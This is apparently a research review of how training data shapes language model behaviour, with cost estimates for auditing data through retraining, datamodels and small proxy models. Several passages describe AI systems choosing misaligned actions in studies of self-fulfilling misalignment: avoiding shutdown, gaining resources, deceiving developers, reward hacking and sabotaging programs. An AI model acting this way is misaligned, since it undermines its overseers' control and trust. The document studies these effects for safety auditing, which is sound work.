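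These scores roughly indicate how much one document matters. If the losses with and without a document were normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, an AUC of 0.7 would mean that the document shifts its own loss by about 0.74σ, and an AUC of 0.55 would mean a shift of a little under 0.2σ. At z = 3 and α = 0.5, detecting the larger shift takes about 66 runs, and detecting the smaller one takes about 1,000. Real documents vary widely around any such average. A document usually affects the prediction of its own text more than it affects anything else, so the effect of one ordinary web page on a model's rate of misaligned answers is probably much smaller than its effect on its own loss.

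*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with simpler tests, which use only the target model's loss. The signal stayed within the noise for texts with one to 1,000 copies in the training data, and appeared only for texts with more copies. Some of this noise arises because the tests compare different texts, some of which are easier to predict than others. Such a test may therefore miss a real effect of 1,000 copies. Retraining removes this source of noise by measuring the loss on the same text in models trained with and without it.

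Hayes and colleagues also measured how much chance affects the attack's decision about a single document. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so documents, changing only the seed that sets the data order, and attacked each copy with the same reference models. The overall AUC was stable, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but many decisions about individual documents changed from copy to copy. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of documents outside the training set, the 127 decisions were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips for 18% of the training documents.

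One likely reason is that a document is easier to detect if the model saw it late in training, and a new data order changes when the model sees each document. So a pool of runs can give a good estimate of a document's average effect but reveal little about its effect in the one model people are using.

### Removing hazardous biology

At the other end of the trade-off, researchers have trained a few models with billions of parameters and changed a large block of the data between them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text about hazardous biology would still lack that knowledge after being fine-tuned on the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage.

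A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents to build the filter. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a trained classifier and removed only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The models trained on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

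The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have got 46% of the original four-choice questions right, so the researchers kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no apparent loss of knowledge in other fields. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt.

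This is strong evidence that the removed documents, taken together, taught the model the missing knowledge. By contrast, accuracy fell by just 12% when Park and colleagues deleted only the abstracts listed as stating certain facts. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. They removed about one document in twelve, which probably also took out most of the text from which a model could infer the facts. But removing so many documents together can't show which of them the model learned from.

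### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues used the same architecture and a similar training recipe to study a disposition instead of a body of knowledge. Several writers on AI safety had suggested that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that misbehave, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. To test it, the researchers compared four conditions:

- **Unfiltered.** This model started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained, and then went through a new midtraining stage.
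- **Filtered.** A blocklist removed text about AI, along with text that mentions other intelligent non-human beings in a negative way. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- **Misaligned examples added.** The data was unfiltered, but about 1% extra consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
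- **Aligned examples added.** This was the same, except that the AI considers the harmful action and chooses the acceptable one.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action, and the misaligned one would help the AI to gain resources, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, they also generated an average of about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text. The figures below are for base models, before any fine-tuning:

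| Condition | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The benefits of filtering and of adding aligned examples carried over to the textbook questions, but the harm from the misaligned examples did not. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model no longer had a preference, not that it had come to prefer the harmful action.

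All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Unexpectedly, the model with misaligned examples was also less misaligned than the unfiltered model after this training, with or without the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it.

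Only the comparison of the filtered and unfiltered models tests something like what an auditor would ask, because it is the only one in which the researchers removed text from the original data. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the removal, since the filtered model also read other documents more often. The two conditions with added examples show what effect new text can have, but not that text of the same kind caused the behaviour of a model trained without the added examples.

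### Does late data matter more?

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only near the end. One set received about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training. Another received the same amount in an extra stage that made up the last 1%. Both approaches changed the base models' answers more than spreading ten times as many synthetic tokens over all of training. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on aligned examples throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices (13.2%) than the one trained on them only in the last 1% (15.2%). The researchers conclude that late changes to the training data provide most of the benefit.

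Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that early data matters a great deal for some behaviours. Retraining only the last tenth of a run takes about a tenth of the compute, but it can miss these effects. They wrote a set of principles for an AI assistant and had a language model add short first-person comments, based on these principles, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with the comments included from the start, only in midtraining, at both times or never, and one further model that learned nothing from harmful documents.

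Their controls were tighter in one respect than those of Tice and colleagues, who changed the timing and the amount together. Here, the models with early comments and those with late comments learned from exactly the same set of tokens. The largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. All of them then received the same fine-tuning.

Models that saw the added comments from the start made fewer risky choices on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Adding the comments only in midtraining brought no improvement. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger models. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), adding the comments only in midtraining worked at least as well as starting early.

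The best time to add data appears to depend on the behaviour. Tice and colleagues' questions are close to their synthetic documents, and even the textbook questions have the same form, which may favour recent exposure. The benefits that Minder and colleagues found shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match the character described in the comments, so the effect of pretraining data on a finished model depends partly on what the developer does afterwards.

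### A replication with a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers started from an existing base model rather than pretraining one from scratch. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, trained another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and left a third copy unchanged. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

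As expected, of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the original questions and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of behaviour in conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one of these tests, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. When the models worked as agents on tasks with several steps, their average scores did not differ significantly.

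These results limit what one can conclude from the original experiment, but they don't overturn it. OpenAI added the documents late and used about 340 million tokens of them, compared with 5.5 billion in Tice and colleagues' main runs. If early exposure matters as much as Minder and colleagues found, a late addition would miss some of the effect. The replication also didn't test filtering, since all three models began with the same pretraining data.

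Other work also suggests that the effects don't extend very far. Tice and colleagues found that aligned examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in many other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with a 70-billion-parameter model. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) still led to wider misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour did remove the wider misalignment.

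### What one run per condition can establish

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition because they could not afford to repeat the runs with other seeds. Their error bars show how the answers varied across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, so they don't measure seed noise.

It is possible to work out how large the seed noise would have to be to cast doubt on each result. Let s be the standard deviation of the misalignment rate across seeds. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of s√2, so a difference d is at least three standard errors from zero only if s is below d/(3√2). On the article questions, the three comparisons with the unfiltered model give:

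| Change to the data | Difference | Seed noise must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples added | 36 points | 8.5 points |
| AI text filtered out | 14 points | 3.3 points |
| Misaligned examples added | 6 points | 1.4 points |

Nobody has measured s for these models. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that language model training is fairly stable across seeds. The 127 identical runs by Hayes and colleagues also suggest that averages over many items vary much less than individual items. However, the seed could shift a model's tendency to choose the misaligned option on all the questions at once, and averaging over more questions would not remove that shift.

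The effect of the aligned examples is the best supported of the three, because it is very large and appeared again in the models that received the examples late and in one that combined them with filtering. The midtraining variants began from the same pretrained weights as the unfiltered model, so noise from pretraining can't explain why their results differ from that model's. The effect of the misaligned examples in the main comparison could easily be noise, although adding them later in training produced larger increases.

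The filtering result matters most for an audit, but it comes from a single pair of pretraining runs, and the unfiltered model was taken from an earlier project. The 14-point difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two more runs of each condition would cost about $220,000 at the rental price used earlier and would give a first estimate of the seed noise, s. With those runs, a 14-point difference would be more than three standard errors from zero if s was below 5.7 points.

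O'Brien and colleagues likewise describe one model for each version of the filter, and they repeat the attacks but not the pretraining. Seed noise is less of a concern in their case, because a model retrained with a different seed would be very unlikely to learn a body of facts that its training data hardly contained.

### Testing a suspect and finding one

In all the large experiments, the researchers already believed that a certain kind of text mattered. They wrote a rule to pick it out or generated more of it, then compared models trained with and without it. A few runs are enough for this if the effect is large. A datamodel is for researchers who don't know which text might matter, because it estimates a weight for every item and they can look for the largest weights.

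| Experiment | Largest model | Runs | Difference between runs | Can it find unnamed causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 112 million parameters | 400 per collection | Random quarter of two million documents | Yes, if one document has a strong effect |
| Hayes and colleagues | 1 billion | Over 4,000 in all | Random half of up to 100 million documents | In principle, but they measured only each document's effect on its own loss |
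| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | Five main variants at each of two sizes | Presence and timing of added comments | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | An unfiltered model and two filtered versions | Hazardous biology | No |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Four main conditions | Text about AI | No |

Choosing which data to test based on a suspicion has two weaknesses. The first is that the suspicion may be wrong, even about the direction of the effect. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology, expecting them to suppress the model's knowledge further, but in their filtered models these documents often raised the test scores. Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories about misaligned AI, and after fine-tuning it behaved better than the unfiltered model. The second weakness is that, although running the experiment can reveal such mistakes,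 it doesn't help researchers choose what to test next.

The other weakness is that retraining without a group of documents measures only the effect of the whole group. Tice and colleagues' filter caught more than 9% of the pretraining data, including news, fiction and technical papers. The result doesn't show whether the effect came from all of this text or a small part of it. The filtered model also still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the article questions. Some of these choices may be guesses, and others may come from text that nobody thought to filter.

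An auditor could divide the suspect group and test each part, but this gets expensive. Suppose the 14-point effect is spread evenly over eight parts, so each contributes 1.75 points, and the seed noise is two points. Detecting one part at z = 3 takes about 24 runs without that part and 24 with nothing removed. Testing all eight parts against the same 24 baseline runs takes 216 runs, or about $12 million for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

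If each run instead includes each part at random with a probability of one half, about 47 runs, costing about $2.6 million, are enough to estimate all eight effects. This is a small datamodel with eight weights. As long as the effects of the parts roughly add up, the auditor can estimate all eight for the cost of estimating one.

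## Do small models respond to training data as large ones do?

A proxy model is a small, cheap model that researchers train to learn how data would affect a larger one, the target model. A proxy that takes 1/175 of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs of Tice and colleagues would cost about $310 per run, if it used its chips equally well. A pool of 3,600 such runs would cost about $1.1 million, instead of $197 million at the larger size. But the pool is only useful if the two models respond to data in the same way.

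They don't have to perform equally well. Let p(S) be the proxy's output after training on a dataset S, and let t(S) be the target's. Suppose that across datasets the two outputs lie on a rising straight line:

t(S) = a + b × p(S)

Taking the difference between two datasets removes the constant a, which holds the gap in general ability:

t(S without R) − t(S) = b × [p(S without R) − p(S)]

Every data effect in the target is then b times the effect in the proxy. Researchers could fit a datamodel on proxies, estimate b from a few target runs, and multiply the datamodel's weights by b. If the relationship is increasing but not linear, the proxy still puts datasets in the right order. A developer could then pick the best dataset, and an auditor could rank suspect sources, but the auditor could not tell from the ranking how far the rate of misaligned answers would fall if one source were missing.

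### Ten very different training sets

Khaddaj and colleagues looked for this linear relationship in language models. Their targets had 760 million parameters, and their proxies had between about 40 million and 760 million. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a proxy with a tenth of the parameters was trained on a tenth of the text and used a hundredth of the compute.

The researchers used ten training sets. Six were samples of one kind of text each: a general mixture, scientific preprints, books, Wikipedia, academic articles and Markdown files. The other four were web pages selected for their expected effect on SQuAD, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Three were selected to improve performance and one to harm it. The researchers trained a model of each size on each set, then measured its loss on six collections of text.

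For each collection, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the targets' ten losses that a straight-line fit to the proxies' ten losses accounts for. The proxies here had 57 million parameters and took 175 times less compute than the targets.

| Test text | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
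| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (a broad mixture of sources) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.65 |

An appendix to the paper by Khaddaj and colleagues describes the same comparison with 80-million-parameter proxies and an 85-fold gap in compute, so the gap behind these figures may be about half what the main text reports. Proxies closer in size to the targets generally agreed with them better. The smallest proxies, which took 370 times less compute than the targets, agreed well with them on four of the six collections but noticeably less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

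With only ten training sets, the R² of 0.65 on SQuAD is an imprecise estimate. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.95, so the true agreement could be poor or nearly as good as on the other tests. The values of 0.99 are much more certain. SQuAD may have the weakest result because four of the ten training sets came from methods that select data for it. An auditor studying the causes of one behaviour is also interested in text with a specific effect on it, and that effect may be harder to carry over from small models to large ones than the effect of swapping books for Markdown.

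A proxy's loss could closely follow the target's loss even when the proxy did no better than guessing, as happened with some proxies on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test about causes and effects. Like the margin of an image classifier, the loss reflects effects of the training data that are too weak to change any answer.

Agreement was less consistent on single test items. The proxy's loss rose and fell with the target's on the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but on far fewer SQuAD questions. Proxies would therefore be less reliable for auditing a single alarming answer than for studying an average over many answers.

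### Attribution with small image models

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether datamodel weights carry over from small models to large ones, but with image classifiers. They estimated the weights from gradients, using the TRAK method of Park and colleagues, and computed the LDS against the outputs of the largest classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the LDS was 0.21 with weights from the largest classifier and at least 0.19 with weights from smaller ones, including some that were 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the weights came from a classifier more than 1,000 times smaller.

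Losing a tenth of the score is a small loss, but the starting LDS of 0.21 is already low, meaning that even the largest classifier's own weights poorly predicted how its outputs change with the data. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the limits of current estimation methods and to randomness in training. These errors could easily obscure a real difference between small and large models. The result supports using small models to save compute with TRAK, but it is only weak evidence that training images have the same true effects at both sizes.

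*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) similarly reports that attribution through a proxy still works when the proxy and the target differ in size, provided that their architectures are similar. It also finds meaningful patterns in attribution scores from randomly initialised language models. These models have learned nothing, so their scores must partly reflect resemblance between texts. Small and large models could therefore produce similar scores because of this resemblance, even if they differ in what they learn.

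The most relevant experiment on images used retraining instead of gradients. In an appendix, Khaddaj and colleagues describe removing up to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retraining two networks, one with 0.7 million parameters and one with 45 million. They removed images at random, those with the highest or lowest TRAK scores, or those most or least similar to a test image. They also removed between a quarter and three quarters of the images in one category. They averaged each result over eight models. The small network's margins were close to a linear function of the large network's, which is what a datamodel needs. But the experiment covered four test images and one simple task, and nobody has published an equivalent for language model pretraining.

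### Choosing between corpora

Developers mostly use proxies to decide which of several datasets to train on. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to the right decision. The team trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora (large collections of text), 14 sizes from four million to one billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at the rental price used earlier. To save compute, they let the extra seeds finish training only at the largest size.

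The main measure is decision accuracy, the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora in which the corpus the proxy ranks higher also gives better results at one billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds. Random guessing would be right half the time. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models, which take about 50 times less compute than the targets, gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute, so each further gain took several times as much compute as the one before.

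The results varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | How well small models predicted the better corpus |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | Reliably, with about 100,000 times less compute |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Well, with little compute |
| HellaSwag | Not at all below a threshold of compute, then steadily better |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Poorly at every size |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | No better than chance until the models were of the target's size |

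The proxy and the target can be scored by different measures. Magnusson and colleagues often made better decisions when they scored small models by the probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy. With probabilities, five benchmarks were more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target's compute, about as much as it takes to train a model with ten million parameters. Two of these were programming tests on which the accuracy of small models was useless as a guide. On two mathematics tests, decisions stayed close to chance unless the researchers scored the target by probability too. As proxies approached the target's size, accuracy became the better guide on some tests.

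Many of the mistakes probably come from seed noise. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points for some corpora on most tests. Suppose the results from two corpora truly differ by d points, and each run has a standard deviation of s. Then a single run on each corpus puts them in the right order with probability

Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 2, this is 96% for a difference of five points, 76% for two points and 57% for half a point. Even a proxy of exactly the target's size would do little better than a coin flip on small differences, unless researchers repeated the runs.

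Other mistakes come from real crossovers, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size cannot predict these. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends for different corpora cross, but found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. They also tried eight versions of fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating to the target size, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

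### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

Magnusson and colleagues chose the training settings for each model size by a fixed rule and used them for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this common practice makes the results fragile. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Different datasets work best with different learning rates, so a comparison at one rate partly measures how well each dataset suits that rate.

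In one example, 125-million-parameter models were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and on a version of it filtered more strictly for repetitive text. DCLM gave better results at the lower of two typical learning rates. A slight increase in the rate reversed the ranking, for the loss and for the average score on five benchmarks.

A laboratory normally tunes settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay (which keeps parameters small) to the dataset it has chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore tuned these three settings separately for each dataset when training the targets they compared with proxies. They trained more than 20,000 models on 23 datasets, with targets of up to one billion parameters.

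With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and tuned targets was below 0.75. For some kinds of text and some benchmarks, it was near zero or negative. Choosing a dataset this way could make the target's loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. When the researchers lowered the proxies' learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxies they tried. With 125-million-parameter proxies and one-billion-parameter targets, it passed 0.95. They recommend rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, compared with the standard 0.0003 for models of that size.

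Very small learning rates would also reduce the compute needed for a pool of subset runs. With these rates, repeated runs gave more consistent rankings, which suggests that seed noise shrinks by more than the data effects do. The proxies also had rank correlations above 0.95 with the targets after only 3,000 of 11,000 training steps.

An audit keeps the training recipe fixed rather than tuning each target separately. If the target behaviour is the loss, this difference should hardly matter when only a little data is removed. Small changes to a learning rate that is already the best one for the full dataset barely affect the loss, so retuning would gain little. But developers don't choose the learning rate to minimise misaligned answers, so even a slight change in it could affect how often the model gives them. For that behaviour, a fixed recipe would be the right comparison.

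### Why very small learning rates help

Wang and colleagues explain their result by looking at a single training step. A gradient, written ∇ℓ, lists how quickly a loss ℓ would change with each of the model's parameters. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope and curvature at one point, gives the resulting change in the test loss:

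change in test loss ≈ −η (∇ℓ_test · ∇ℓ_train) + (η²/2) (∇ℓ_trainᵀ H ∇ℓ_train)

The first bracket measures alignment, which is how much a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the test loss. The second measures curvature, which is how the slope of the test loss changes along the step. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss.

Call the alignment a and the curvature term c, and compare two datasets. The difference between their effects is

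−η(a₁ − a₂) + (η²/2)(c₁ − c₂)

and it changes sign at η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(c₁ − c₂). Take invented values of a₁ = 1.0 and a₂ = 0.9, with c₁ = 30 and c₂ = 10. The first dataset is better aligned, but it also has more curvature. The order flips at η = 0.01. At a rate of 0.005 the first dataset lowers the test loss more, and at 0.02 the second one does.

Halving the learning rate halves the alignment term but quarters the curvature term, so at a very small rate only alignment matters. Alignment mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text, and small and large models tend to rank datasets by it in the same order. Wang and colleagues checked this by summing the alignment over the first 2,000 steps for models with 125 million and 774 million parameters. Across the 23 datasets, the two models' totals had a correlation above 0.98 at small learning rates and above 0.8 at standard ones.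 The small model's alignment also predicted the ranking of the tuned targets, with a correlation of about 0.88, even at learning rates where its final loss predicted that ranking poorly.

They also derive a limit on the learning rate, which is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two datasets. Two datasets that differ by a few documents have almost the same alignment, but this doesn't rule out datamodels, because the limit assumes the worst about curvature. When a small fraction of the data is removed, the differences in alignment and in curvature both shrink in proportion to that fraction, so the learning rate at which the order flips stays about the same. The one-step argument therefore gives no reason why small removals should carry over worse than large ones. Small removals are still harder to measure, because seed noise doesn't shrink with the size of the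 removal.

### Behaviours that depend on later learning

Training a language model takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change as the model learns. A document's gradient may not align with a test's gradient at first but align strongly later. For example, a model early in training can learn only vocabulary and grammar from a story about an AI system that deceives its developers. Once the model associates the word "AI" with its own role in a conversation, it might also learn something from the story about how to behave. Adding up the alignment over all of training would capture this change, but only along the large model's own training path.

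Very small learning rates make the difficulty worse because they keep the proxy close to its starting point. Wang and colleagues note that such rates are too slow to train a useful model. Their proxies work well partly because the loss on ordinary text depends heavily on how closely the training data resembles that text. Resemblance can predict other behaviours much less well, as Park and colleagues found when they deleted abstracts that stated certain facts.

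The supporting evidence also comes mostly from early or simple learning. The alignment check covers only the first 2,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Wang and colleagues prove that small learning rates preserve the ranking of datasets in sufficiently wide random-feature models. Such a model computes a fixed set of random functions of its input and learns only how to weight them, so the proof doesn't cover the learning of new internal features, on which a behaviour like deception would probably depend.

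Very small learning rates improved the rankings on multiple-choice benchmarks as well as on the loss, which is some evidence that the method does more than measure resemblance. But small models already make some progress on these benchmarks. For a behaviour that emerges late in training, a proxy with a normal learning rate may be noisier but more relevant, and nobody has compared the two kinds of proxy.

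### The best mixture changes with model size

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, give evidence that the effects of data can change systematically as models grow. They studied midtraining with five kinds of text: English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge (textbooks and reference works). A mixture is the share of the training tokens that comes from each. They modelled the loss as

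loss = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

where M is the size of the model and sᵢ is the share of one underlying kind of content i. They estimate C and each K, α and β from the results of small models.

If every β were the same, a change in model size would multiply all the data effects by the same factor, giving the straight line that a datamodel needs. If the βs differ, the effects shrink at different rates and their ranking can change. Suppose that, in a small model, adding some text of type A lowers the loss by 10 units and adding text of type B lowers it by 6, and that A's effect shrinks as M^−0.4 and B's as M^−0.2. The two effects are equal when the model is about 13 times larger. At 100 times larger, A lowers the loss by 1.6 units and B by 2.4. A datamodel fitted on the small models would give A the larger weight, which would be wrong for the large one.

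Li and colleagues saw signs that small and large models respond differently to training data when they trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and knowledge. Moving from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as moving from the small model to the medium one. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3, so the loss on knowledge kept falling with model size after the gains in mathematics had slowed. According to their fitted law, the best mixture for larger models has more knowledge and less mathematics and code.

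They then tested the law on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 1.2 billion of its 55 billion parameters for each token. The models used to fit the law had at most 150 million active parameters out of seven billion. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the data mixture from the law scored 0.532, compared with 0.514 for the mixture from a method that optimises on small models and ignores size, and 0.496 for the best mixture designed by hand.

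A shift in the best mixture can make the disagreement between sizes look larger than it is. At the best mixture, the gain from adding a little of one kind of text equals the loss from having less of the others, so a slight change in any of these effects can move the best mixture a long way. The small-model mixture was less than two points worse on average than the mixture from the law, and it beat the one designed by hand. The main problem for a datamodel is that no single value of b converts proxy effects into target effects. An auditor would need a separate conversion for each kind of data, and proxies of several sizes to estimate it.

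### Large differences and small ones

Most comparisons of small and large language models use whole datasets that differ a great deal. A datamodel depends on much smaller differences. Two random halves of a web crawl with billions of documents contain nearly the same mix of content, and an auditor may want to remove a source that makes up less than 1% of the text. Small and large models may not respond similarly to these small differences, even if they do to large ones.

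R² falls when the datasets are more alike, even if the proxy's error stays the same. Suppose the part of the target's loss that a proxy can predict has a standard deviation of 0.4 across datasets, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.04. Then R² = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.04²) = 0.99, as high as the best results of Khaddaj and colleagues. With the same error, R² falls to 0.5 if the predictable part has a standard deviation of 0.04, and to 0.06 if it has a standard deviation of 0.01.

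Whether the error stays the same depends on its source. Seed noise doesn't shrink as the datasets become more alike, but researchers can average it out with more runs. Real differences between small and large models probably do shrink, because a minor change to the data rarely has a major effect at only one model size. The results from retrained image classifiers are consistent with this, but the results on mixtures are less encouraging. Li and colleagues raised or lowered one kind of text at a time by only a fifth, and model size still affected which mixture was best.

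Some of the language-model experiments removed a single source, but the overall scores can't show whether proxies ranked the resulting datasets correctly. Wang and colleagues made six of their 23 datasets by leaving one source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, out of the Pile. These six share most of their text, so they might well rank next to one another. If they did, a proxy could reverse the order of all six, rank everything else perfectly, and still have a rank correlation of 0.965. The full Pile was also not among the 23 datasets, so the experiment can compare removing Wikipedia with removing GitHub, but it can't compare either with removing nothing.

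Magnusson and colleagues included the complete Dolma corpus and four versions of it, which leave out code, both code and mathematics, Reddit, and a set of instruction data called Flan, respectively. These five versions form only ten of the 300 pairs, so a proxy could misrank all ten and lose just over three percentage points of decision accuracy. But the researchers have released all the models, so anyone could check whether small models predict the effects of these removals at one billion parameters, including on new tests, without further pretraining. The three fully trained seeds at the largest size would also give a rough measure of the noise.

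Smaller removals may be impossible to check this way. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes tests of data removal on models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Removing a small subset of the training texts changed performance only marginally, even when the researchers chose the texts that seemed most influential. When the true effect is close to zero at both sizes, seed noise can make a good proxy look useless. Confirming that such small effects carry over would require many runs of the target model, which the proxy is meant to replace.

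The targets are also small by current standards. The largest dense model in these studies (one that uses all its parameters for every token) has about one billion parameters. The largest run in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what Tice and colleagues used for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. If a frontier run cost $1 billion and the budget for 3,600 proxies was $100 million, each proxy would have to use about 36,000 times less compute than the target. Khaddaj and colleagues found that some agreement between language models had already weakened at a 370-fold gap. Magnusson and colleagues found usable signals across gaps of 10,000-fold or more, but only for choosing between whole corpora on certain benchmarks.

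## What if the small model does not show the behaviour?

Suppose an auditor trains 3,600 proxies with 100 million parameters each, and none of them gives a deceptive answer. A datamodel fitted to these results would assign every document a weight of zero, including any that make the target model deceptive.

A small model could easily fail to show the behaviour, because it may lack the necessary abilities or misbehave too rarely for a test to catch. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the person believes, and then choose words that keep that belief false. To sabotage a program, it has to understand the program well enough to break it without anyone noticing. Even if a model gives a deceptive answer to one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 questions will find none about 90% of the time.

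Small models can also appear misaligned when they are only incompetent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that common tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. Across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, the paper also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A proxy and a target with the same rate may therefore misbehave differently.

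### Measuring probability instead of counting answers

The usual remedy is to measure how probable a misaligned answer is, without waiting for the model to give one. Researchers take a prompt x, a misaligned answer m and an aligned answer a, and compute

margin = log P(m | x) / |m| − log P(a | x) / |a|

where |m| and |a| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Without the division, a longer answer would look less probable simply because it has more tokens. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use this measure, which does for language models roughly what the classifier's margin did for images.

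Here is an example with invented numbers. Source A contains stories in which AI systems deceive people, and source B contains technical writing about AI. Both answers are ten tokens long, and the table gives the average natural log-probability per token.

| Proxy's training data | Misaligned answer | Aligned answer | Margin | Misaligned answers in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
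| Without source A | −3.4 | −2.0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Without source B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −1.0 | 0 |

With all the data, the misaligned answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable than the aligned one, and without source A it is about 1.2 million times less probable. Counting answers would almost certainly miss this difference, but the margin falls by 0.4. If the margin's standard deviation between runs is 0.2, the formula for the number of runs implies that detecting the effect of A at z = 3 takes about nine subset runs.

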